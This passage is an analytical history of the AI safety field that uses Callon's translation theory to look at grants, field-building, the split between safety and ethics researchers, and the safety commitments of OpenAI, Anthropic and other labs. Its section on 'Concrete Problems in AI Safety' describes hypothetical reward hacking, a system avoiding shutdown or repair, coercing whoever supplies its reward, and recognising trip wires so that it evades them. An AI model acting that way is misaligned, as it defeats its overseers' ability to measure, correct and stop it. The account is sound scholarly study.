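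They think the boundary matters because it affects who receives funding and whom governments consult as experts. This is part of how they chose their own definition. They ask which definition would do most to reduce harm, and they conclude that researchers who study bias or privacy should have a place in those discussions. People who think extinction outweighs every other harm may accept the definition and still object to how it divides attention.

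Bareis and colleagues examined how academic papers argue that AI poses a catastrophic risk. They searched Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024 and found 233 records on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they had 81 peer-reviewed articles, and at least two of the three reviewers read each one. Many of the papers measure AI against human abilities or link the loss of control to machine consciousness, often without explaining how a machine would become conscious. Many also quantify the risk. One estimates that advances in language agents could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%, while another proposes 5% as an acceptable limit. Almost none discusses the chips, investment and political conditions that such a future would depend on.

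The reviewers are openly critical of this literature, and their selection of papers limits what they can show. Their search terms favoured papers that explicitly mention extinction or loss of control, and they excluded books, blogs and commentaries, which they acknowledge dominate the debate. We can learn little from their results about technical work on making systems reliable. The results do suggest that some later authors make a weaker case than Bostrom did. His paperclip machine needs a goal and the ability to pursue it, but it doesn't need to be conscious for the argument to work. He also discussed vested interests and national rivalry, which most of the 81 papers ignore.

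Outside academic journals the disagreement is sharper. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos, each from a different camp. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky spoke on a panel in Puerto Rico, warns of extinction and wants international action to halt or strictly regulate development. The investor Marc Andreessen treats faster technological growth as the solution to every material problem, and regulation and the safety programme itself as obstacles. The Distributed AI Research Institute, from the field of AI ethics, wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. One text cannot represent a whole camp, but Andreessen and the two institutes clearly disagree on what everyone must pass through.

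### Did others need the programme?

Recognition was easy to obtain in 2015. Dependence, which problematization also requires, is harder to find.

Russell and colleagues did argue that others depended on safety research, at least for ordinary reliability. They quoted Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who had argued in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. If so, researchers who want people to use robots and companies that want to sell them both need safety research. Weld and Etzioni both signed the letter, but they had reached this view two decades earlier, so the advocates of 2015 had not persuaded them of it.

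The document's reasons for working on the control of superhuman systems were prudence and duty. A researcher could accept both and still believe that his next paper, his company's next product and his field's reputation did not depend on anyone solving the problem. The Future of Humanity Institute nevertheless welcomed the conference and the letter as bringing "greater attention and acceptance" to the research it had been promoting. They certainly brought attention, but most signatories could have agreed with the text they accepted before reading Bostrom.

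DeepMind is a partial exception. According to Madrigal, Hassabis had made an AI ethics board a condition of the company's sale to Google, which suggests he thought responsible use had to be secured before the technology went further. But he set that condition before the conference, and a founder who already shared the concern is weak evidence that the definition persuaded others.

The answer to the first test question is therefore a qualified no. AI researchers widely accepted that the problem deserved study, and some accepted that their own success required reliable systems. There is little sign that they or the companies thought their aims depended on solving control, and the letter contained no demands of governments. The Future of Life Institute has since asked for far more. In a statement of September 2025, which has 134,015 signatures on the institute's page, it called for a prohibition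 on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Under such a law, developers would need a solution even if nobody had persuaded them that they needed one.

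## Interessement: how machine learning researchers were drawn in

Researchers could sign the 2015 letter without changing their work. To change that work, the advocates had to compete with conference deadlines, the topics that supervisors and reviewers rewarded, and the belief, memorably expressed by Andrew Ng, that nobody could yet do anything useful about dangerous AI. Callon's biologists used a mesh bag, the collector, to separate the larvae from the starfish. The advocates' equivalents were grants, research problems, fellowships, workshops and prizes. We can examine each as Callon examines the collector, by asking what it offered researchers, what it separated them from and what it assumed about them.

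### The grants of 2015

Musk's pledge in Puerto Rico became a $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute. In the first half of 2015 the institute invited proposals for about $6 million of it, and nearly 300 applicants responded. Open Philanthropy, which followed the process closely, concluded that there were more good proposals than the money could fund and added $1,186,000. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced 37 winning teams and planned awards totaling $7 million, or roughly $190,000 a team.

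The winning projects covered a wide range of subjects. Three aimed to have AI systems learn what people prefer by observing them. Another, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concerned superintelligent systems. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on getting AI systems to explain their decisions, and others studied the economic effects of AI or human control over weapons. As with the letter, a researcher could take part without accepting Bostrom's argument.

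Open Philanthropy described these as the first grants explicitly intended to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. The grants were based on the assumption that academics would take up the subject if somebody paid them and if experts from their own field judged the proposals.

Some of the terms put applicants off. The institute capped overheads (the share a university keeps for running costs) at 15% and told finalists that proposals below $100,000 had a better chance. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason. It also thought the winning projects included too little deep learning, the method behind much of the recent progress in AI. The grants may therefore have had the least effect on the people whose work mattered most. Open Philanthropy decided to ask people in the field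 to comment on the application process before the next launch, a change similar to the one in Callon's study, where the biologists had to adapt Japanese gear to Breton tides.

It is less clear whether the grants changed what anyone worked on. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere. A grant for work a researcher already intended to do doesn't cut any of that researcher's ties, though it may still encourage others to apply.

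### Open Philanthropy's diagnosis

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made risks from advanced AI a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, its head, Holden Karnofsky, put the chance of "transformative AI" arriving within 20 years at at least 10%. He meant AI that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. He expected the results to be mostly good, but thought the risks were serious and that too few people were working on them.

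Few people at the organizations concerned with these risks had much experience of mainstream machine learning, and machine learning researchers had little cultural or institutional incentive to think about the risks. Karnofsky wanted the field's top researchers to take the lead, and he planned programmes such as fellowships so that more people would understand both subjects.

Karnofsky also saw how recruitment could fail. Loud warnings might lead to inaccurate press coverage and premature regulation, and researchers who opposed regulation might become hostile to the whole subject. He thought that regulating AI at that point would probably be unhelpful. Promoting lines of research without leading researchers' agreement might also make everyone take that research less seriously. In Callon's terms, he was trying to weaken the link between AI risk and the headlines, so that researchers could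 take an interest in the risk without seeming to endorse the headlines.

Karnofsky's staff requested conversations with 35 AI and machine learning researchers whom they did not know well, and made a particular effort to find sceptics. They held 25, about three quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. Most of the researchers seemed generally supportive, though Karnofsky added that this did not mean they agreed with everything he had written. A few prominent people whom the staff expected to be very sceptical declined to talk, so support was probably weaker than the conversations suggest. Most of the researchers had also spent little time on the subject, which makes their support close to what Callon calls consent without discussion.

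### A robot that closes its eyes

Dario Amodei, who had helped Open Philanthropy review the first applications in 2015, was then at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) restated the danger as a set of research problems. Its six authors came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. One of them, Paul Christiano, had led a project that won a grant in 2015. Callon's triangle separates those who draw others in from those who are drawn in, but here some people were both.

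The paper is about accidents, which can happen when designers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process or make other mistakes in building a system. It illustrates five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: it disables its vision so that it won't find any mess.
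- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, although it can rarely stop to ask whose they are.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

Reward hacking is the clearest example of the restatement. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns which earn the most reward, a number from a formula its designer wrote. The formula is only a substitute for what the designer wants. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can earn full reward by closing its eyes. If it earns reward for cleaning up messes, it may make messes to clean up, as Russell and colleagues' robot vacuum cleaner does.

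Amodei and colleagues look for general causes of such failures. If a designer notices that a robot uses a lot of bleach when it cleans well, and rewards it for using bleach, the robot may pour the bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. Amodei and colleagues also mention a real case in which an evolutionary program was supposed to design a circuit that kept time but produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

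Bostrom's paperclip machine starts from the same mistake, but it also has reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. Karnofsky's own example of reward hacking, from earlier in 2016, partly resembles Bostrom's. A system sets its reward sensor to report the highest possible value, then avoids shutdown or repair for as long as it can. It might seem safe in tests because it would find this strategy only once it was sophisticated enough and had enough data about the world.

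The cleaning robot that closes its eyes leaves only a dirty floor, which somebody eventually notices, but several of Bostrom's concerns survive in the details. Amodei and colleagues say that a system which has found an easy source of reward won't be inclined to stop, and that it has an incentive to coerce or harm a person who supplies its reward. They suggest leaving a deliberate weakness in a system as a "trip wire", so that designers can stop it if it exploits the weakness. But they warn that a sufficiently capable system might recognize the trap and avoid it. This is very close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, though they treat it as a practical drawback of one testing method.

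"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" leaves out extinction and superintelligence, along with Bostrom's demand that developers solve the control problem before they build a superintelligent machine. It argues that accidents can be discussed productively without extreme scenarios, which can lead to imprecise speculation. It also says that designers of today's simpler systems can often correct these failures as they go along, whereas Bostrom's argument is about a system that would prevent its designers from correcting it.

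In exchange, researchers received problems they could start on. To limit side effects, Amodei and colleagues consider penalizing a robot according to how much its surroundings differ from their initial state. Such a robot would resist every change, including changes that people make. A better penalty compares the world with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box, which it might drop if it stopped moving. Amodei and colleagues suggest starting with a simulated room full of obstacles such as vases, and testing whether a system can learn to avoid them without being told to. Such experiments were a direct answer to Ng's objection. Karnofsky added a link to the paper in his own post on 24 June.

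"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" assumes that what researchers learn from simple cases, such as a robot knocking over a vase, will still apply to systems that could do serious damage. Callon's researchers made a similar assumption when they used collectors in St Brieuc Bay, expecting the scallops there to behave like Japanese ones. Amodei and colleagues expected the problems in the paper to become more important as AI improved. That is a reason to study them early, but it does not show that the solutions will work on more advanced systems.

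### Fellowships, workshops and prizes

Daniel Dewey, who had helped draft the 2015 letter and its research priorities, became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) called Open Philanthropy's strategy "field building". He proposed tracking the field's size and quality because it is hard to tell whether a grant has improved the long-run future.

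Dewey said that a research field needs professors to supervise students, students who want to work on its problems, and places to meet, and that each depends on the others. Open Philanthropy made large grants to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal. Its research interests were unusual and hard to explain, so the staff spent a lot of time talking with professors and students before deciding what to fund. It planned a fellowship for doctoral students. Dewey expected them to produce much of the best work because they would start thinking about the problems early. It also held a workshop for grantees and potential grantees, and Dewey said they "quickly jumped on board". People who hope for a grant have some reason to seem enthusiastic, but Dewey also reported that they were exploring new ideas close to their existing fields.

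By 2021, safety workshops and panels had become regular events at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, three of the main AI conferences, according to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021). The field still had no conference of its own.

Prize contests required less commitment from researchers. The EA Crux Project, a reference site, describes a 2022 contest on how to find out what an AI system believes, rather than what people would approve of it saying. The organizers received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but no one has claimed the $50,000 and $100,000 prizes for a solution.

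The table gives one interpretation of these devices.

| Device | What it offered | What it separated researchers from | What it assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to professors | Money for their own time and for students | Funders with other priorities | Existing skills would suit the problem |
| Doctoral fellowships | Support early in a career | Dependence on a supervisor's funding | People who started early would stay |
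| Workshops | An audience among colleagues | The impression that the subject lay outside machine learning | Interested colleagues would make it respectable |
| Prizes | Payment for a good idea | Very little, since entrants could keep their jobs | Newcomers could make progress quickly |

The fellowship is the closest to Callon's collector, because both aim to catch the young before they settle elsewhere.

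Open Philanthropy had more trouble with AI strategy, the study of how governments and companies should respond to advanced AI. Dewey said he wasn't sure how to build that field, because no academic discipline had people with the right knowledge. Machine learning researchers already had the necessary skills, and he had found it easier than expected to agree with them on what research would be useful.

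Money explains only part of what followed. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that funding and research "almost never arrive together". Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, received about 37 times the scientific attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. That ratio depends heavily on which money one counts, and a list of grants omits the salaries of researchers at AI companies. The same analysis finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023 in what had been a "one-donor field".

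### Belonging without believing

Grants can explain why a researcher tries a subject, but they are less helpful in explaining why people stay. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues took up that question in their 2024 study of field-building. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes the study as an ethnography based on observation of forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. The abstract published by Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, names four sites where the community sustains itself:

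1. online community-building, through career advice and web forums
2. forecasting of AI progress
3. AI safety research
4. prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues argue that building community and producing knowledge reinforce each other at these sites. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career to reduce risks from AI and keeps reading safety papers on the forums. The same community provides the student's friends, career advice and reading. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports that the study found a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, a relatively small group with considerable influence on policy, and a danger of intellectual monoculture.

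Ahmed explained her criticism in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, beginning with why she and her co-authors had written their study. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the community, and she wanted to understand what effect the money would have. Some computer science professors used grants from his fund to buy themselves out of teaching for a semester, and thought of the money as "just a grant". People wearing clothes with effective altruist slogans or logos told her that they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. She and her colleagues had also seen forum posts suggesting that people not mention a project's connection to effective altruism. She wanted the kind of disclosure that people expect when the tobacco industry pays for research.

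Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, said in the same interview that a well-funded "funnel" pulls scientists into a specific ideology. The professors don't fit this account neatly, because the grants changed how they spent a semester but don't seem to have changed their opinions. Ahmed's point about disclosure holds either way, because their work adds to the field's standing whether or not they share its aims. Callon's biologists could similarly count the larvae without the larvae sharing their aim of restocking the bay.

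Everyone interviewed was a critic of the movement, so listeners heard no defence of it. But some of its supporters have had similar worries. In 2016, Karnofsky listed being in an "echo chamber" among his risks, because his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing his views. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and so shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. Devices that separate recruits from ordinary academic pressures may also separate them from people who would tell them they were wrong.

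### The rival definition

Researchers who wanted to prevent harm from AI could also choose AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased decisions and who is responsible for them. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller contrast how the two fields explain failure. Safety researchers often blame a wrongly specified objective, while ethics researchers are more likely to blame the institutions and historical inequalities that an AI system reproduces, and to ask whose interests the objective served.

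Critics of AI safety often say that concern about unlikely catastrophes diverts money, talent and attention from people AI is already harming. Engineers often reply that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague to act on when building a system.

The 2015 documents had kept these subjects together, and that year's grants paid for work on employment and weapons. In 2016 the subjects began to separate. Amodei and colleagues say they strongly support work on privacy, fairness, economics and policy, then set it aside to discuss accidents. Karnofsky gave lower priority to economic disruption because he thought it would probably be more gradual, less extreme and somewhat less neglected. Both choices were reasonable for people trying to define a manageable programme, but together they left much of AI ethics outside it.

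Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the resulting gap. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, ethics and security, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations joined people in the same category. Roytburg and Miller describe these as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or on ethics. That is hard to reconcile with their count that 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record.

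Roytburg and Miller also state in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Their detailed results are about authors rather than papers, and show that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Almost all of this concentration would therefore exist even if the two fields mixed freely, because most paths in the network run through a few well-connected people.

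Another of their results is better evidence of a divide. Of all pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance. The gap is real but much smaller than the abstract suggests. Co-authorship also misses people who read and cite each other but haven't written a paper together.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated less across disciplines and tended to value research with human subjects less. Several technically minded interviewees nevertheless criticized their colleagues for reducing complicated harms to a single score. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so researchers with no interest in the other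 field are probably under-represented. The results fit the idea that the experimental style that attracted machine learning researchers to safety also made some other kinds of evidence seem less relevant, but the survey cannot show which came first.

### Sympathy and commitment

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how much priority society should give to AI safety research. About half wanted more in 2016, and 70% did in 2023. Those who wanted more safety research did not necessarily plan to do any themselves.

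Papers are a better measure of commitment because they take months to write. Roytburg and Miller classed 2,874 (2.8%) of the 102,329 papers they collected as purely about safety. Another 609 combined safety with ethics, bringing the share to 3.4%. The number of papers on safety or ethics rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, so interest was growing, though the conferences were also publishing more papers overall.

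Few authors came back to the subject. Of the 9,634 people who had written only about safety, 1,233 (about 13%) had more than one paper in the set. The share was about 14% among people who had written only about ethics, so the low rate may reflect conference publishing more than AI safety. The method also removes some of the most active people from the safety-only group, because anyone who writes several papers is more likely to touch on ethics and be classed as "mixed". And the set leaves out preprints, journals and company reports, where a good deal of safety research appears. The 2.8% figure therefore probably understates the true level of commitment, but that level is still far below the 70% who wanted more research.

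For some doctoral students and grant holders, these devices probably displaced the rivals, as the collectors did for the larvae. In the field as a whole, they added a subject without displacing the existing ones. *Concrete Problems* hardly tried to displace them, since it appealed to researchers by showing that they could work on safety using the methods, experiments and conferences of ordinary machine learning.

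### On machine learning's terms

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, came to think this approach had been a mistake. In his view, the two communities had different basic concepts. Alignment researchers talked about systems that follow instructions or understand their own situation. Machine learning researchers were used to specifying goals through reward functions, and even the idea of telling an AI what to do in plain language did not fit easily into that framework.

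Alignment researchers tried to translate their ideas into the language of machine learning, and Ngo thinks the work was slow and seldom rewarding. They met objections that seemed to them like nitpicking, and he suspects that some machine learning researchers were looking for reasons to reject the claims. Translation also distorted the ideas. His example is "goal misgeneralization", which describes a system learning the wrong goal from its training. Ngo objects that the term implies there was one correct way to generalize, when the difficulty is that nobody has defined one. He also criticizes his own paper, which he wrote largely to explain alignment in the language of deep learning. He blames Open Philanthropy, other groups and his past self for pushing engagement too hard, and wishes they had given early ideas more time to develop before exposing them to machine learning's standards.

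He concedes that machine learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers state their claims precisely and connect them to existing literature. He is also less sure about Owain Evans's work on "out-of-context reasoning", where putting an idea in machine learning terms seems to have helped people do interesting experiments. And he thinks many of the alignment community's current concepts, including "scheming", are vague or confused. This rather weakens his case, because outside critics might have helped to sharpen them.

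Callon treated each change to the gear at St Brieuc as a concession by the biologists to the larvae. In those terms, Ngo believes that the advocates conceded too much. His evidence is mainly his own experience, and there is no way to test what a more private field would have produced. Ngo also says that ideas such as situational awareness eventually won acceptance because they described large language models better than the older concepts did. If so, researchers accepted some ideas because of how the models behaved, after years of careful translation had failed to persuade them.

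## Enrolment: what AI companies agreed to do

Machine learning researchers could take up safety without giving up their other work, but an AI company that accepts a role in the advocates' programme may have to hold back a product, give computers to a team that earns nothing, or let a competitor get ahead. Some companies have bargained over their roles, as Callon's scientific colleagues did, while others have come closer to consenting without discussion, as the fishermen's delegates did. Five of their commitments show how well each kind of agreement held once keeping it risked a loss for the company.

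### Helping a rival to finish

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. AGI is a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of work, and OpenAI feared that competition to build it would leave no time for safety precautions.

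On paper, this role was very demanding, because OpenAI would have to stop competing with a rival and help it instead. But OpenAI alone would judge whether the rival shared its values, whether it was cautious enough and how likely it was to succeed. The specifics were left to "case-by-case agreements", and nobody outside the company could require it to start negotiating one. No other developer promised anything in return. This is close to consent without discussion, since OpenAI agreed in advance to an arrangement whose terms nobody had settled.

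The clause was useful to OpenAI even though it had not yet required the company to give anything up. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites it, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

Euronews (2026) reported that the promise no longer appears in the principles OpenAI published in April 2026. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the only remedy is to share the technology so broadly that nobody has the ring. This is a serious objection to the Charter clause, because helping the leading project to finish would concentrate that power in one project, but it also suits a company with strong competitors. OpenAI never announced that a rival had met the condition, so nobody knows whether it would have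 kept the promise.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI warned in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence could lead to human disempowerment or extinction and might arrive within the decade. It announced a team, Superalignment, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, would lead it with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured to date. Compute is the use of the specialized chips that train and run AI models, and every other team in such a company wants it too.

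OpenAI had now accepted a problem much closer to Bostrom's than to the one in the 2015 letter, and had promised a fifth of its compute to work on it. The announcement also advertised jobs, and the compute would attract researchers who could not work without it. In Callon's terms, this was a transaction in which researchers brought their skill and reputation in return for a promise of compute.

The terms were looser than most readers probably noticed. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, which would become a smaller share of its total as it bought more. It promised this compute to "the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute, with Superalignment as its main bet. It also spread the 20% over four years, so on a strict reading it has until July 2027 to keep the promise.

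In mid-May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that his group had spent months "sailing against the wind", that it had sometimes struggled for compute, and that safety had come second to products. A few days later Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had received far less compute than promised and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

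The sources are anonymous, and some may have had grievances. Leike described the shortage under his own name but gave no figures. OpenAI does not appear to have published any that settle the matter, and it could say that other teams' work counted towards the 20%. The evidence is therefore good that the team was short of compute, but much weaker on how much the company as a whole used for alignment. Still, a company that meant to put a fifth of its compute into a problem would hardly refuse requests from the main team working on it and then close that team within a year. I would count this trial of strength as failed, though nobody can prove it without the compute figures.

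Leike soon joined Anthropic to continue the same work. This reverses what happened at St Brieuc, where the delegates agreed but the fishermen did not follow them. In this case, the organization gave up the role it had announced, while the people who had accepted that role continued in it.

### If and then

In September 2023 Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, became the first company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. The levels require stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning that the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be much use for causing a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased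 the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing) and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give warning with a sixfold margin before the real danger. If a test gave warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it wrote that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this would not make it acceptable for its own to do so.

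Advocates helped write this role. Anthropic credited Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a testing organization now called METR, with the general approach and much advice. Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, worked with METR on the idea and promoting it to companies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and later led the rewrite of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay giving his own views, Karnofsky recalls three aims: to make companies hurry to build safeguards, since missing their own standards would be embarrassing; to let regulators copy whatever worked; and to help everyone learn more about the risks. He says a voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal.

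METR's introduction to such policies included an exception. A developer might continue its work if its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. In this bargain, the company accepted tests and safeguards, and the advocates accepted that it might not stop alone.

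Anthropic's first exit clause was narrower than METR's. It applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would consult governments before using it. Supervision was largely internal. A Responsible Scaling Officer on the staff would report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had a say in choosing the board. Anthropic could also change its own commitments, since the board could amend the policy after consulting the trust.

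The policy did impose a burden on Anthropic. In May 2025 the company could no longer make a good case that its newest model fell short of ASL-3 on biological weapons, so it switched on the stricter safeguards. The main one was a set of classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. According to Karnofsky, staff had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep them cheap to run, answer customers whose harmless requests they blocked, rule on exemptions, and get partners who sold the models elsewhere to run the same screening. He believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something like the policy. As the architect of its successor, he has reason to think well of such policies, but his account is easier to believe because he also says he is unsure the result was worth the effort.

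Anthropic missed or relaxed other requirements as they came due. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted finishing one round of tests three days late, among other lapses it considered minor, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The first policy had promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic dropped the equivalent promise in March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3, because it found that dangerous capabilities do not develop in distinct levels. In the month it activated ASL-3, it also stopped requiring the ASL-3 security standard to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could manage such a theft and that misuse by many ordinary users was the greater worry. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism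 Forum from the time of the launch, was more critical of the company's record.

Each change has a respectable reason, and none is large. Their timing is more informative, because companies have no reason to amend a requirement that nobody has yet had to meet. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force after all these changes, still opened by describing itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

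### Sixteen signatures at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the day of Fortune's report, OpenAI, Anthropic and fourteen other companies agreed to a common set of promises at a summit in Seoul. The British government published them as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more organizations had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris that month. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them.

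Signing the commitments required little of OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had frameworks. Companies with less to go on were promising to write down, within nine months, limits they had not yet worked out, and their signatures look much more like the consent of Callon's delegates. Each company chose its own thresholds, so any of them could easily avoid strict limits. Companies could also withhold details from the public when disclosure would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the document as proposed but not enacted, which is reasonably accurate because no court or regulator could enforce it.

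There was already reason to doubt such commitments. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four leading developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park, to open their systems to testing before release. Politico had found in April that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether voluntary commitments were enough, it answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The companies fairly clearly benefited, since governments publicly praised them as responsible and demanded nothing binding.

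### An exception for careless rivals

OpenAI adopted its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a few months after Anthropic's and revised it in April 2025. Under the revised framework, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold in an area such as biology or hacking needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

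The revision also added a provision under which OpenAI might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks in the world had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them, so outsiders would learn of an adjustment mainly from OpenAI.

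Anthropic had already made a similar change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces it to the second version of the policy, released in October 2024. In that version, the "extreme emergency" became any case in which another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the American government to act. At both companies, the excuse for lowering safeguards had widened in about a year and a half from the actions of a rogue state to those of an ordinary competitor.

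The AI companies understandably made their restraint depend on what the others did. A fisherman might sincerely agree to leave the reserve alone and still not want to be the only one who does. But he could at least talk to the other crews, while the companies did not bargain with one another, and each remained the judge of what the others had done. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it has used its clause. Keeping the clause unused has no downside for the company and lets it respond quickly if a rival lowers its safety standards.

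### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's own pledge lasted until 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for AI that could dramatically speed up research, including research on AI. Anthropic thinks the industry should be able to argue strongly that neither a hostile state nor a company's own chief executive could use such a system to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and published reports on the risks. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

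Under its new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two cases. If it has a clear lead, it will delay for as long as it believes the lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that all its serious competitors can show their models are safe, it will delay until it matches them. The policy requires no delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is the case where the old pledge mattered most.

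Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons on the same day. It had expected dangerous capabilities to be obvious when they arrived, but they were not. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for any company alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report according to which security that could stop the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's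 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

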